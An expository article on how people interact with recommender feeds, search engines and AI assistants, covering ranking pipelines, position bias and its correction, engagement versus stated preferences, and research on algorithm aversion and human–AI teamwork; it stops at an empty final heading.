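# How People Respond to and Reshape Recommender Systems, Search Engines and Digital Assistants

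## How do people and these systems act on each other?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, usually based on a person's past behaviour. Recommender systems fill YouTube's home page, TikTok's video feed and the "For You" feed on X. A search engine also selects and orders items, but it starts from a typed query. A digital assistant, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, writes an answer, and the person can reply to it. These categories now overlap. Google places a machine-written summary, the AI Overview, on some results pages. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that Google had joined these summaries with AI Mode, its conversational form of search.

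All of these systems learn from how people respond to their outputs, and those outputs also change what people do. This makes click records harder to interpret than they seem.

This interaction also matters to many people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced on October 28, 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Google's AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by July, according to Pichai. These figures can't be added together to get a total number of people, because many people use more than one of the products, and monthly figures include people who open an app once a month, whom weekly figures often miss. YouTube says its recommender system learns every day from over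 80 billion pieces of information, which the company calls signals.

### A video feed

Suppose a runner with a sore knee opens a video feed. She sees one video at a time and swipes when she has had enough. The software has to find the few videos she will see from an enormous stock in about the time the app takes to open. A detailed model would be far too slow to examine every video, so engineers split the job into stages.

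*E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on recommender engineering, describes the three usual stages of a recommender system. Candidate generation uses fast, rough methods to cut billions of items down to a small set that might be relevant. Ranking then scores the items in that set with a more sophisticated model, which typically predicts the chance of a click or the viewing time. Re-ranking adjusts the list for other aims, such as variety, fairness and revenue.

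X publishes the code for its feed, so the stages are easier to follow than on most platforms. The company released the code for its new, transformer-based algorithm on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The May version (X, 2026) draws candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts by everyone else. For the second group, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another model does the same for each post, and the software keeps the posts whose numbers match the user's best. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

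Then comes the scoring. A transformer (the type of neural network behind most chatbots) takes the user's history and estimates the probability of 15 different actions for each remaining post. The list includes liking, replying, sharing and lingering, and also blocking the author or reporting the post. A simple sum turns these estimates into one score:

Final score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

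Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a block, a post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block (post A) scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A post with a 5% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a block (post B) scores 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.25. B ranks higher because it is more likely to get a reply, even though it is half as likely to get a like and twice as likely to get a block. If a reply had a weight of only 1, A would rank higher. The model's predictions are the same in both cases, so the order depends on the weight that someone at the company chooses for replies.

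After scoring, the software lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts and keeps the top ones. X also reports removing every hand-written rule about which features make a post relevant. The model learns relevance from sequences of user engagement (measured interaction with content), so its scores depend almost entirely on past behaviour.

This staged design may not last. *TGR* (2026) describes it as the common industry design of the past decade, but also lists newer systems that merge retrieval and ranking into one generative model. One reason for merging them is that people experience a list as a whole, whereas the older stages score items one by one. Much of the newer systems' evidence about what people like still comes from behaviour.

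### What the feed records

The runner swipes past two cooking clips. She watches all of a video about knee injuries, likes a clip of a mountain race and presses "Not interested" on a video about golf.

People give these systems both implicit and explicit feedback. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the system treats as a sign of preference, such as clicks, skips and viewing time. TikTok says its system can learn from how long someone watched a video and whether they finished it. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement, such as a like or a "Not interested" selection. YouTube uses both kinds, including watch history, search history, likes, dislikes and "Not interested" selections.

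Researchers don't all separate explicit from implicit feedback in the same way. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, count a like as implicit, while Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, count it as explicit. Explicit seems more natural, since a like button exists for giving a verdict.

Explicit feedback takes effort, so only a small share of users give it, and Li and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that this skews the data towards more expressive users. Implicit feedback is plentiful but ambiguous. Systems have usually treated it as a sign of liking, but our runner watched the knee video because it scared her. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that people finish videos out of enjoyment, out of fear or to check whether a claim is true, and that viewing time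 can't reliably distinguish these reasons.

Companies look at more than watch time. YouTube sorts viewers' responses into appeal (did people choose to watch?), engagement (did they keep watching?) and satisfaction (did they enjoy it?). Satisfaction is the hardest to observe, because viewing logs don't directly record enjoyment.

Her viewing also affects what strangers see. YouTube's recommendations depend partly on how a video performs when it is offered to viewers, and TikTok's depend partly on what people with shared interests enjoy. By finishing the knee video, she has slightly raised its chances of reaching other runners.

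### A search

Next she types "knee pain after running" into a search engine. She gets a summary at the top, some links and perhaps an advertisement for a knee brace. The search company can record the query, the results and their order, what she clicked and whether she came back to search again. Li and colleagues point out that search engines have long used clicks as evidence of what a query means and which pages are relevant to it. Clicks on advertisements also earn the company money. Her click on the third link may help train the ranking for the next person who searches for knee pain.

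If she reads the summary and closes the page, the company can't tell from the lack of clicks whether she found her answer or gave up. It would learn more from a follow-up question.

People also adapt their queries to the system they are using. Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, reports Pichai's figure that queries in AI Mode are about three times longer than traditional searches. Some of that gap may come from people taking their complicated questions to AI Mode and typing the short ones elsewhere, but some of it probably comes from users learning that full sentences now work. The longer queries then give Google a different kind of data to learn from.

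### A conversation with an assistant

The linked pages give conflicting advice, so the runner asks an assistant whether she should race on Sunday. It asks where the pain is, she explains, and it suggests resting for a week. When she objects that she has trained for months, it offers a compromise, and she presses the thumbs-up.

This record can include her reasons, her objection, the rewritten answer and the rating, which is much more information than a click provides. Whether the company uses any of it to train a later model depends on its policy and her settings.

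Human ratings enter an assistant's training through a score. In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r, known as the reward signal. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a lead of one point means about 73%. The assistant then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody needs to rate the new answers, so a limited set of human judgements, including the raters' mistakes, shapes a vast number of replies. Companies can also build a reward signal from users' thumbs-up ratings.

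### The feedback loop and its main assumption

The following evening, the feed shows the runner more videos about knees. She watches two of them, partly because they are there. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape people's behaviour and that behaviour trains the next outputs. In a similar case from Trattner, someone spends two weeks reading about an illness while a friend awaits test results. The results are reassuring and both people move on, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness.

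Feedback loops between people and these systems run at different speeds. X fetches a user's recent engagement history each time it assembles their feed, so a like can change the next batch of posts before the model is retrained. Retraining on those records is slower, but it changes the model for everyone. Similarly, an assistant can respond to an objection within the conversation, but its general behavior changes only with further training.

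The loop also limits what a system can learn. If the feed never offers the runner a video about swimming, her record will contain no reaction to one, whether or not she would have been interested.

Most learning from behaviour relies on the assumption that a user's reaction reflects the content and not the algorithm that chose it. Cen and colleagues state this assumption using Z for an item, B for a behaviour (say, listening to a song for 50 seconds and pressing "like") and U(Z, B) for what the user gets out of responding to Z with B. A "naive" user picks whichever B gives the highest U(Z, B) right now, regardless of the algorithm. If everyone were naive, people would react to a given song in the same way under any algorithm, and a company could safely train a new algorithm on records collected under the old one.

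This is a convenient assumption, and it is probably close to true for some reactions. Someone who can't stand a song will tend to skip it whoever suggested it. But there are well-known ways for it to fail:

- People look at and click what sits higher on the screen, whatever its quality (position bias).
- They defer to the machine, and this becomes overreliance when the output is wrong and their own judgement or a simple check would have been better.
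- They practise steering, which means changing their behaviour now in order to influence what the system shows later.
- They may undergo a preference shift, a change in what they want as distinct from a change in what the system shows them.

Any of these could explain why the runner watched a knee video to the end. It may have been the first thing on the screen, or she may have trusted the feed to know what was relevant to her. She may have let it play to get more videos like it, or a week of such videos may have made her worry about her knees.

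### How researchers measure the effects

Researchers can rarely tell from behavioural records alone which explanation is right, so much of the best evidence comes from randomized experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment group, which receives some change, or a control group, which does not. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, taste, mood and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance can explain, the change caused the difference.

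Cen and colleagues used this method to test the assumption directly. They built a music player and told a random half of their participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. They told the other half only that they wanted to learn about the general population's taste. The two groups behaved differently during the listening sessions, and the songs could not explain the difference because the player drew them at random from the same pool for everyone.

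Researchers often report effects on yes-or-no outcomes in percentage points. If 40% of the control group and 44% of the treatment group click a link, the effect is 4 percentage points. The same difference can also be reported as a 10% relative increase, which sounds more impressive.

Many studies report effects on outcomes measured on a scale in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose people rate a political party from 0 to 100, the standard deviation is 20 points and a treatment raises the average rating by 2 points. The effect is then 2/20 = 0.1 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 54th percentile. Using this unit, readers can compare studies that have different scales.

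People don't always do what an experiment asks. If researchers assign 1,000 people to use a chronological feed for a month and 400 never switch, comparing the control group with only the 600 who complied would undo the randomization, since people who follow instructions probably differ from people who ignore them. So researchers usually compare everyone assigned to the new feed with everyone assigned to the old one, whether or not they switched. This effect by assigned group tends to understate what the new feed does to those who use it. If it is 3 percentage points and 60% complied, the effect among those who complied is 3/0.6 = 5 points, provided that nobody in the control group switched and that the assignment made no difference to the people who ignored it.

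## What does a click reveal about what a person wants?

The runner searched for "knee pain after running" and clicked the third link. The search company can't be sure from her click that this link answered her question better than the others, or that she was glad to have read it. People click partly because of where a result sits on the page, so clicks are a biased measure of relevance. People also click on things they would rather not have spent time on, so even a perfect measure of what attracts them would leave out what they endorse on reflection.

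Engineers have a decent correction for the first problem. For the second they mostly have to ask people, which has difficulties of its own.

### Google results in the wrong order

Much of the early evidence on the first problem comes from two small experiments on Google's results page. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) gave Cornell students ten questions to answer with Google, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York, and tracked their eye movements. The first experiment produced usable recordings for 29 students. They looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first one much more. Lower results got less attention, especially those that required scrolling.

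The researchers ran a second experiment to check whether Google had simply put the best result first. This time they secretly changed the order for some students. Of the 16 students with usable recordings, six saw Google's own order, five saw the top two results swapped and five saw the whole list reversed. None of them suspected anything. Judges separately ranked the results by how promising they looked.

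On 36 of the swapped pages, the judges preferred the second result to the first. The students clicked only the first result on 10 of those pages and only the second on 7. When the judges preferred the first result, the students clicked it alone 15 times and the second alone once. The cleanest comparison is probably the one where the judges considered the two results equal. In those cases, across the normal and swapped pages, students clicked only the first result 20 times and only the second 4 times. Joachims and colleagues call this "trust bias", since the students seem to have trusted Google to put better results higher.

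Relevance still affected clicks. With the list reversed, the average click moved down from rank 2.66 to rank 4.03, and students clicked less often overall. They also clicked on worse results than students who were shown better pages, so a click depends partly on how good the other results are.

Sixteen students is a tiny sample, and Google's page has changed a lot since 2005, so the exact numbers can't be relied on today. But later research on ranking treats position bias as a basic fact about click data.

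One way around the bias is to read clicks as comparisons. If the runner clicked the third link, she had probably looked at the first two and passed them over, so she seems to have preferred the third to both. In the first experiment, preferences inferred this way matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time. Guessing would match them 50% of the time, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The rule works because it only uses clicks that go against the order on the page. For the same reason, it yields no preferences when someone clicks the first result and leaves.

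### Dividing by the chance of looking

A more general correction starts from the examination model, which *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) describes in two steps. A person looks at the result at a given rank with some probability, and having looked, either finds it relevant and clicks or moves on. So:

Chance of a click = chance that the person looks at the result × chance that it attracts someone who looks

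If the company knows the chance that people look at a result, it can divide the result's click rate by that chance. Suppose a search engine shows the same page 1,000 times. Result A is at rank 1, where people look 90% of the time, and gets 270 clicks. Result B is at rank 5, where people look 20% of the time, and gets 100 clicks. A has the higher click rate, 27% against 10%. But about 900 people looked at A and 200 looked at B, so A attracted 270/900 = 30% of those who looked and B attracted 100/200 = 50%, which means B should move up.

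Engineers get the same effect in training by counting each click as 1 divided by the chance that the user looked at the result, so a click on A counts as about 1.1 clicks and a click on B counts as 5. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) supplied the theory. If those probabilities are correct and there is enough data, a model trained on the reweighted clicks ends up the same as one trained on true relevance labels.

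Search companies can't track every searcher's eyes, so they estimate how likely people are to look at each rank. The most direct method is to shuffle some results at random. If the same results get clicks 30% of the time at rank 1 and 10% of the time at rank 5, people presumably look at rank 5 a third as often. The ratio is enough to order the results, because multiplying every probability by the same number leaves their order unchanged. However, shuffling gives some searchers a worse page.

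Another option is to assume a curve for how often people look at each rank. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) uses (1/rank)^η, where η measures the severity of the bias. With η = 0, people look at every rank equally often, and with η = 1, they look at rank 5 a fifth as often as rank 1.

Engineers can also try to use ordinary click records to estimate both how likely people are to look at each rank and how relevant each result is. This avoids the shuffling but can go wrong. When *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) applied the method to clicks from a real search engine, the estimated probability of looking didn't fall at lower ranks, which is implausible given how people read a page. The paper suggests this happened because real click records also contain invalid clicks, malicious clicks and effects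 of how each result looks. Its engineers instead used click rates to derive fixed weights, which rise from 1 at the top to 1.89 at rank 5 and 2.51 at rank 10.

These choices can change the winner. With a weight of 1.89, B's 10% would count as about 19%, so A would stay ahead with 27%. In the original example, B wins only if people look at rank 5 less than a third of the time.

### When the correction fails

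Knowing exactly how likely people are to look at each result doesn't remove trust bias. The formula assumes that rank affects only whether people look at a result, but the Cornell students favoured the first result even though they looked at the top two about equally. Dividing by the chance of looking would still give the first result too much credit.

The correction also can't help a result that nobody sees. If a good page sits at rank 80, it gets no clicks, and zero clicks multiplied by any weight is still zero. Results that people rarely see have a milder problem. If only 1% of people look at a result, a single accidental click on it counts as 100. Engineers can cap the weights, but then some of the original bias comes back.

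The probability that a person looks at each result also depends on the page design, so adding an AI Overview at the top would mean estimating these probabilities again. Under the formula, a missing click means that the person either didn't look or wasn't interested, which is wrong for someone who deliberately doesn't click in order to influence what the system shows them.

### Crisps and salad

Now suppose the correction works perfectly and the company knows exactly what attracts each person. It still might not know what they want.

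*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

Their model splits a person into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. "System 2" looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. If an item appeals to system 1, the person moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave.

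The outcome depends on four quantities. Each item is worth v on average to system 2 while system 2 is still interested, and the person could have spent that time on something else worth W. After each item, system 2 is still interested with probability q. An item hooks system 1 with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness".

A visit then has two phases. In the first, system 2 is getting something out of it. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going, for p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W. Adding the phases together gives:

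Expected length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that the person wants five items on average. Here is what happens as the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes:

| Moreishness (p) | Average items per visit | Net value to the person |
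|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

An engineer who can see only the middle column would think things were going very well until the person quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content with the longest visits leaves the person with a net value of exactly zero. They connect the sudden drop to heavy users who announce one day that they are deleting their accounts.

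The engineer could also have made the content better. If q rises to 8/9 while p stays at 0, visits last nine items, the same as in the third row of the table, but the net value is 9 instead of 1. A company that looks only at session length can't tell these two cases apart, even if it cares only about its users' welfare.

In this model, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing the person's net value if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value per item. In many realistic cases, though, content that is harder to put down is also more enjoyable, so engagement and value rise together only up to a point. Engagement can also mislead when content isn't moreish, for example when a series of long instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough.

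The model is theoretical, and some of its assumptions are debatable. It treats only system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, so the pleasure of an irresistible video adds nothing to her welfare, which is as much a moral judgement as a modelling choice. The model also assumes that people correctly anticipate how a visit will go on average. Someone who keeps underestimating how long she will scroll could keep opening the app even though it leaves her worse off, and the company would never see her leave, which would have warned it of the problem.

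### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for this gap on Twitter, as X was then called. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about every post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it. Because each person rated both sets, differences between people can't explain the results.

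The engagement ranking selected angrier posts, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. The posts it selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people reported feeling worse about the other side (0.17 standard deviations) but also slightly happier (0.12).

Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its choices of political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. The clearest conflict between people's behaviour and their ratings is therefore over political posts.

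The researchers then built a third feed from each person's answers. They scored a post 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty posts available. This stated-preference feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed.

Asking people what they want may give them a calmer feed that is also more one-sided. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side. The feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. The researchers avoided most of this problem when they broke ties in favour of posts without such hostility, which suggests that it isn't inevitable. They also had only about twenty posts per person to work with, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. A platform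 could find civil posts from the other side in a much larger pool.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating every post in a survey differs from scrolling. X has also replaced its algorithm since the study.

A later study of X suggests that some kinds of engagement are much further from people's stated values than others (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). The researchers collected feeds from 715 Americans in September and October 2024, used a language model to label the values in each post, such as caring or tradition, and compared these with the values that participants held. Posts from accounts that participants followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with participants' own values, on a scale where 1 means the same order of priorities and −1 means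 the reverse. The values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15.

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies barely correlated with those values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), which makes sense if people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but in the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could weigh up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If a company treats an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will tend to show the person more posts that anger them.

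That explanation is plausible but unproven. The engagement data contain only 961 actions by 149 people, which would mean roughly 65 replies, and Epstein and colleagues say the causal claim still needs to be tested. If the explanation is right, much of the trouble comes from the weight on replies, which a company could change while still using behavioural data.

### The case for trusting behaviour

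The first problem with asking people what they want is that they rarely answer. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, puts a one-tap question about satisfaction under some of its videos. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those viewers respond. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, while every view produces a watch time. The research platform in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) also got very little response to its weekly surveys, though its designers had tried to keep them short.

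People's answers can also be aspirational. When *Alexandria* (2025) let participants choose which values to promote in their feeds, popular choices included knowledge (72.3%), usefulness (56.8%) and wisdom (54.5%). Participants might be better off with more wisdom in their feeds, but asking for it in a survey takes no effort, and they might still scroll past it. Economists have traditionally trusted people's actual choices more than their survey answers, partly for this reason and partly because participants may give the answers they think researchers want to hear.

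Behaviour is somewhat related to satisfaction. On Kuaishou, people engaged less than usual with videos they said they were dissatisfied with, and more than usual with videos they said they were satisfied with.

Some survey answers are poor predictors of what people do next. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions on one of Meta's platforms, with around 60,000 to 76,000 answers to each. Using past behaviour and other records, their model predicted with 78.0% accuracy whether someone would come back the next day. Adding the person's answer about whether a video was worth their time left accuracy at 78.0%, and adding their answer about whether it matched their interests raised it only to 78.2%. Adding their answer about how likely they were to return for similar posts raised it to 83.0%.

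How much this counts against the first two questions depends on why people return. In the crisps model, returning is a good sign because system 2 decides whether to open the app. In real life, people also open apps out of habit. A person can be quite sure she will come back tomorrow and still wish she wouldn't, so a question about returning measures something closer to the company's goal than to what she wants on reflection.

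### Ranking by what people say

Companies increasingly combine data on behaviour with survey answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by Meta's older rules for inferring interests. A small model trained on the survey answers raised this share to 63.2%.

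This model learns to predict survey answers from the main system's predictions of behaviour. A few answers can therefore affect the ranking for people who never answered a survey. Videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost, and those with a low one move down. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, so the company didn't have to give up engagement to use people's answers, at least in this case.

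Meta also reports better retention from this system, even though answers about interests were found to barely help predict who returns. Both can be true because a better ranking changes many of the videos a person sees, whereas each answer covers only one. The gains aren't always large, though. When Bakhshi and colleagues used predicted intent to return in a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, although "Not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

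In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) re-ranked people's X feeds by the values they said mattered to them. A language model labelled the values in each post, and the ranking combined these labels with the weight each person gave to each value. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people could tell the value-based feed from their ordinary one, although this was harder when they adjusted several values at once.

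The two feeds' orderings of posts were almost unrelated, averaging 0.06 on a measure where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The task was to recognize one's own values in a feed, so the result doesn't show whether people would still choose that feed after using it for a month.

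## When do people rely on a machine's advice, and when do they reject it?

Trust in an assistant is an attitude, such as a runner's belief that it gives good advice about knees, while reliance is an act, such as skipping a race because the assistant told her to rest for a week. She might trust the assistant and race anyway because she has already paid the entry fee, or distrust it and still rest because she can't get a doctor's appointment. People can also trust an assistant for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, for example because it flatters them.

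Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People can fail by following wrong advice (overreliance) or by rejecting advice that was better than their own judgement (underreliance). Reducing one can easily increase the other, so a study that only reports how often people followed advice can't show whether they used it well.

### Weight of advice

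For numerical estimates, researchers measure reliance with the weight of advice. A person makes an estimate, sees the advice and then makes a final estimate:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the runner guesses that a course has 100 metres of climbing. An app estimates 160, and she revises her guess to 130. Her weight of advice is (130 − 100)/(160 − 100) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the app and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

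This number doesn't measure whether she did well. She should have fully adopted the advice if the course really has 160 metres of climbing, but kept her first estimate if it has 100.

If her errors and the app's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight to give the app's estimate is s²/(s² + a²), where s is the typical size of her errors and a is the typical size of the app's. This weight minimizes the average squared error of her final estimates over many trials. If s and a are equal, it is 0.5. If her errors are typically 20 metres and the app's are 10, it is 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8.

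The same average weight can also result from very different behaviour. The average is 0.5 if everyone moves halfway towards the advice, but also if half the people ignore it and the other half copy it.

### Seeing a model make mistakes

The best-known evidence that people reject good advice comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They received eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well that person had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

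The researchers randomly varied what people saw beforehand. Some saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants next to the true results, some made their own predictions and saw the true results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for 10 new applicants.

The model was the better choice. Its predictions were off by 22 percentile points on average, while people's own were off by 27. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who had seen it predict more accurately than they did.

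Seeing the model's errors lowered people's average confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale. Seeing their own, larger errors lowered their confidence in themselves only from 2.70 to 2.47, a drop that could be due to chance. It was reasonable to lose some confidence in a model that misses by 22 points, but people didn't judge themselves by the same standard.

Pride can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared when people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. It appeared again when 1,036 people ranked American states by airline passengers, a task in which human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The results were weaker in an earlier version with 410 people, where the drop in choosing the model among those who had seen it predict better could have been due to chance.

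### The same advice with a different label

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them advice of 163 pounds and let them revise their guess. The man weighed 164 pounds. Half the participants were told that the advice was other people's average estimate, and half that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, since averaging people's guesses is a simple algorithm.

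In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people gave advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. People also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice when they predicted song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

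People who prefer algorithms can still underuse them. In another experiment, participants read that the algorithm's estimate combined 314 people's guesses. If those guesses had independent errors, the formula above would put the best weight for the estimate above 0.99, but participants gave it 0.34. They gave a single person's advice less weight, 0.24, but that was closer to the best weight for such advice.

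### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 experiments, people who hadn't seen the model's results either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. People often start out willing to use an algorithm and become less willing after they see it fail.

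People's confidence in their own judgment also matters. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone past results. They found that 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. When Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for predictions within 20 percentile points of the truth instead of 5, people grew more confident in their own predictions and chose the model less often, though their confidence in the model stayed about the same.

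Experts seem especially reluctant to take advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals with 301 members of the public on four estimates, including forecasts about Brexit and cyber sanctions. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or other people. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. But the accuracy comparison covers only three events, so it's weak evidence that discounting advice generally makes experts less accurate.

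Whether people rely on a machine's advice also depends on the kind of task. Logg and colleagues review earlier studies in which people preferred friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to those of a recommender system. People may have good reason for this preference, since a friend can know things about their taste that aren't in the system's data.

Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes another proposal, that people accept algorithms when deciding for others but resist them when deciding for themselves. This doesn't fit the airline result very well, because most participants preferred the algorithm to their own estimate when their own bonus was at stake.

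People also differ in their preferences. *Do People Like Algorithms?* reports surveys in which at least a third of people clearly preferred either a human or an algorithm, and brief information favouring the other option didn't change their preference.

Finally, people become more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output, even slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in three studies with paid forecasting tasks. People's changes can make a forecast worse, but if they can move it by at most two points, they can add at most two points to its error. In the admissions study, people who rejected the model could expect about 4.5 points of extra error.

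### When two heads are worse than one

Even when people use an AI's advice, the two together may not outperform whichever is better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people and AI performed separately and together.

People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 on a scale similar to standard deviations, but 0.23 worse than whichever partner was better alone. The losses were clearest in tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did 0.19 better on average than the better partner alone. That gain could be chance because there were only 34 such results, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically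 significant.

When people were better than the AI, the combination of the two beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. When the task was classifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%.

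In over 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision. Suppose the AI is right with probability a. The person replaces a share r of its right answers with wrong ones and corrects a share c of its wrong answers. Then:

Accuracy of the pair = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

The pair beats the AI only if the person corrects more answers than they spoil. This requires c/r > a/(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the chance that the person corrects a wrong answer, and r is the chance that they spoil a right one. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the person must be more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The people classifying birds easily exceeded this ratio. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 images.

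Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but there is also a simpler reason. People who have the final say and ignore the AI's advice are as accurate as they would be alone. That matches the better partner's accuracy if the person is better than the AI, but falls short of it if the AI is better.

People can still add something to a machine's judgment. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined humans and AI systems were more accurate than humans or AI systems alone, because the two made different errors that partly cancelled out. The study pooled several opinions, which differs from giving one person the AI's answer and letting them make the final decision.

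### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

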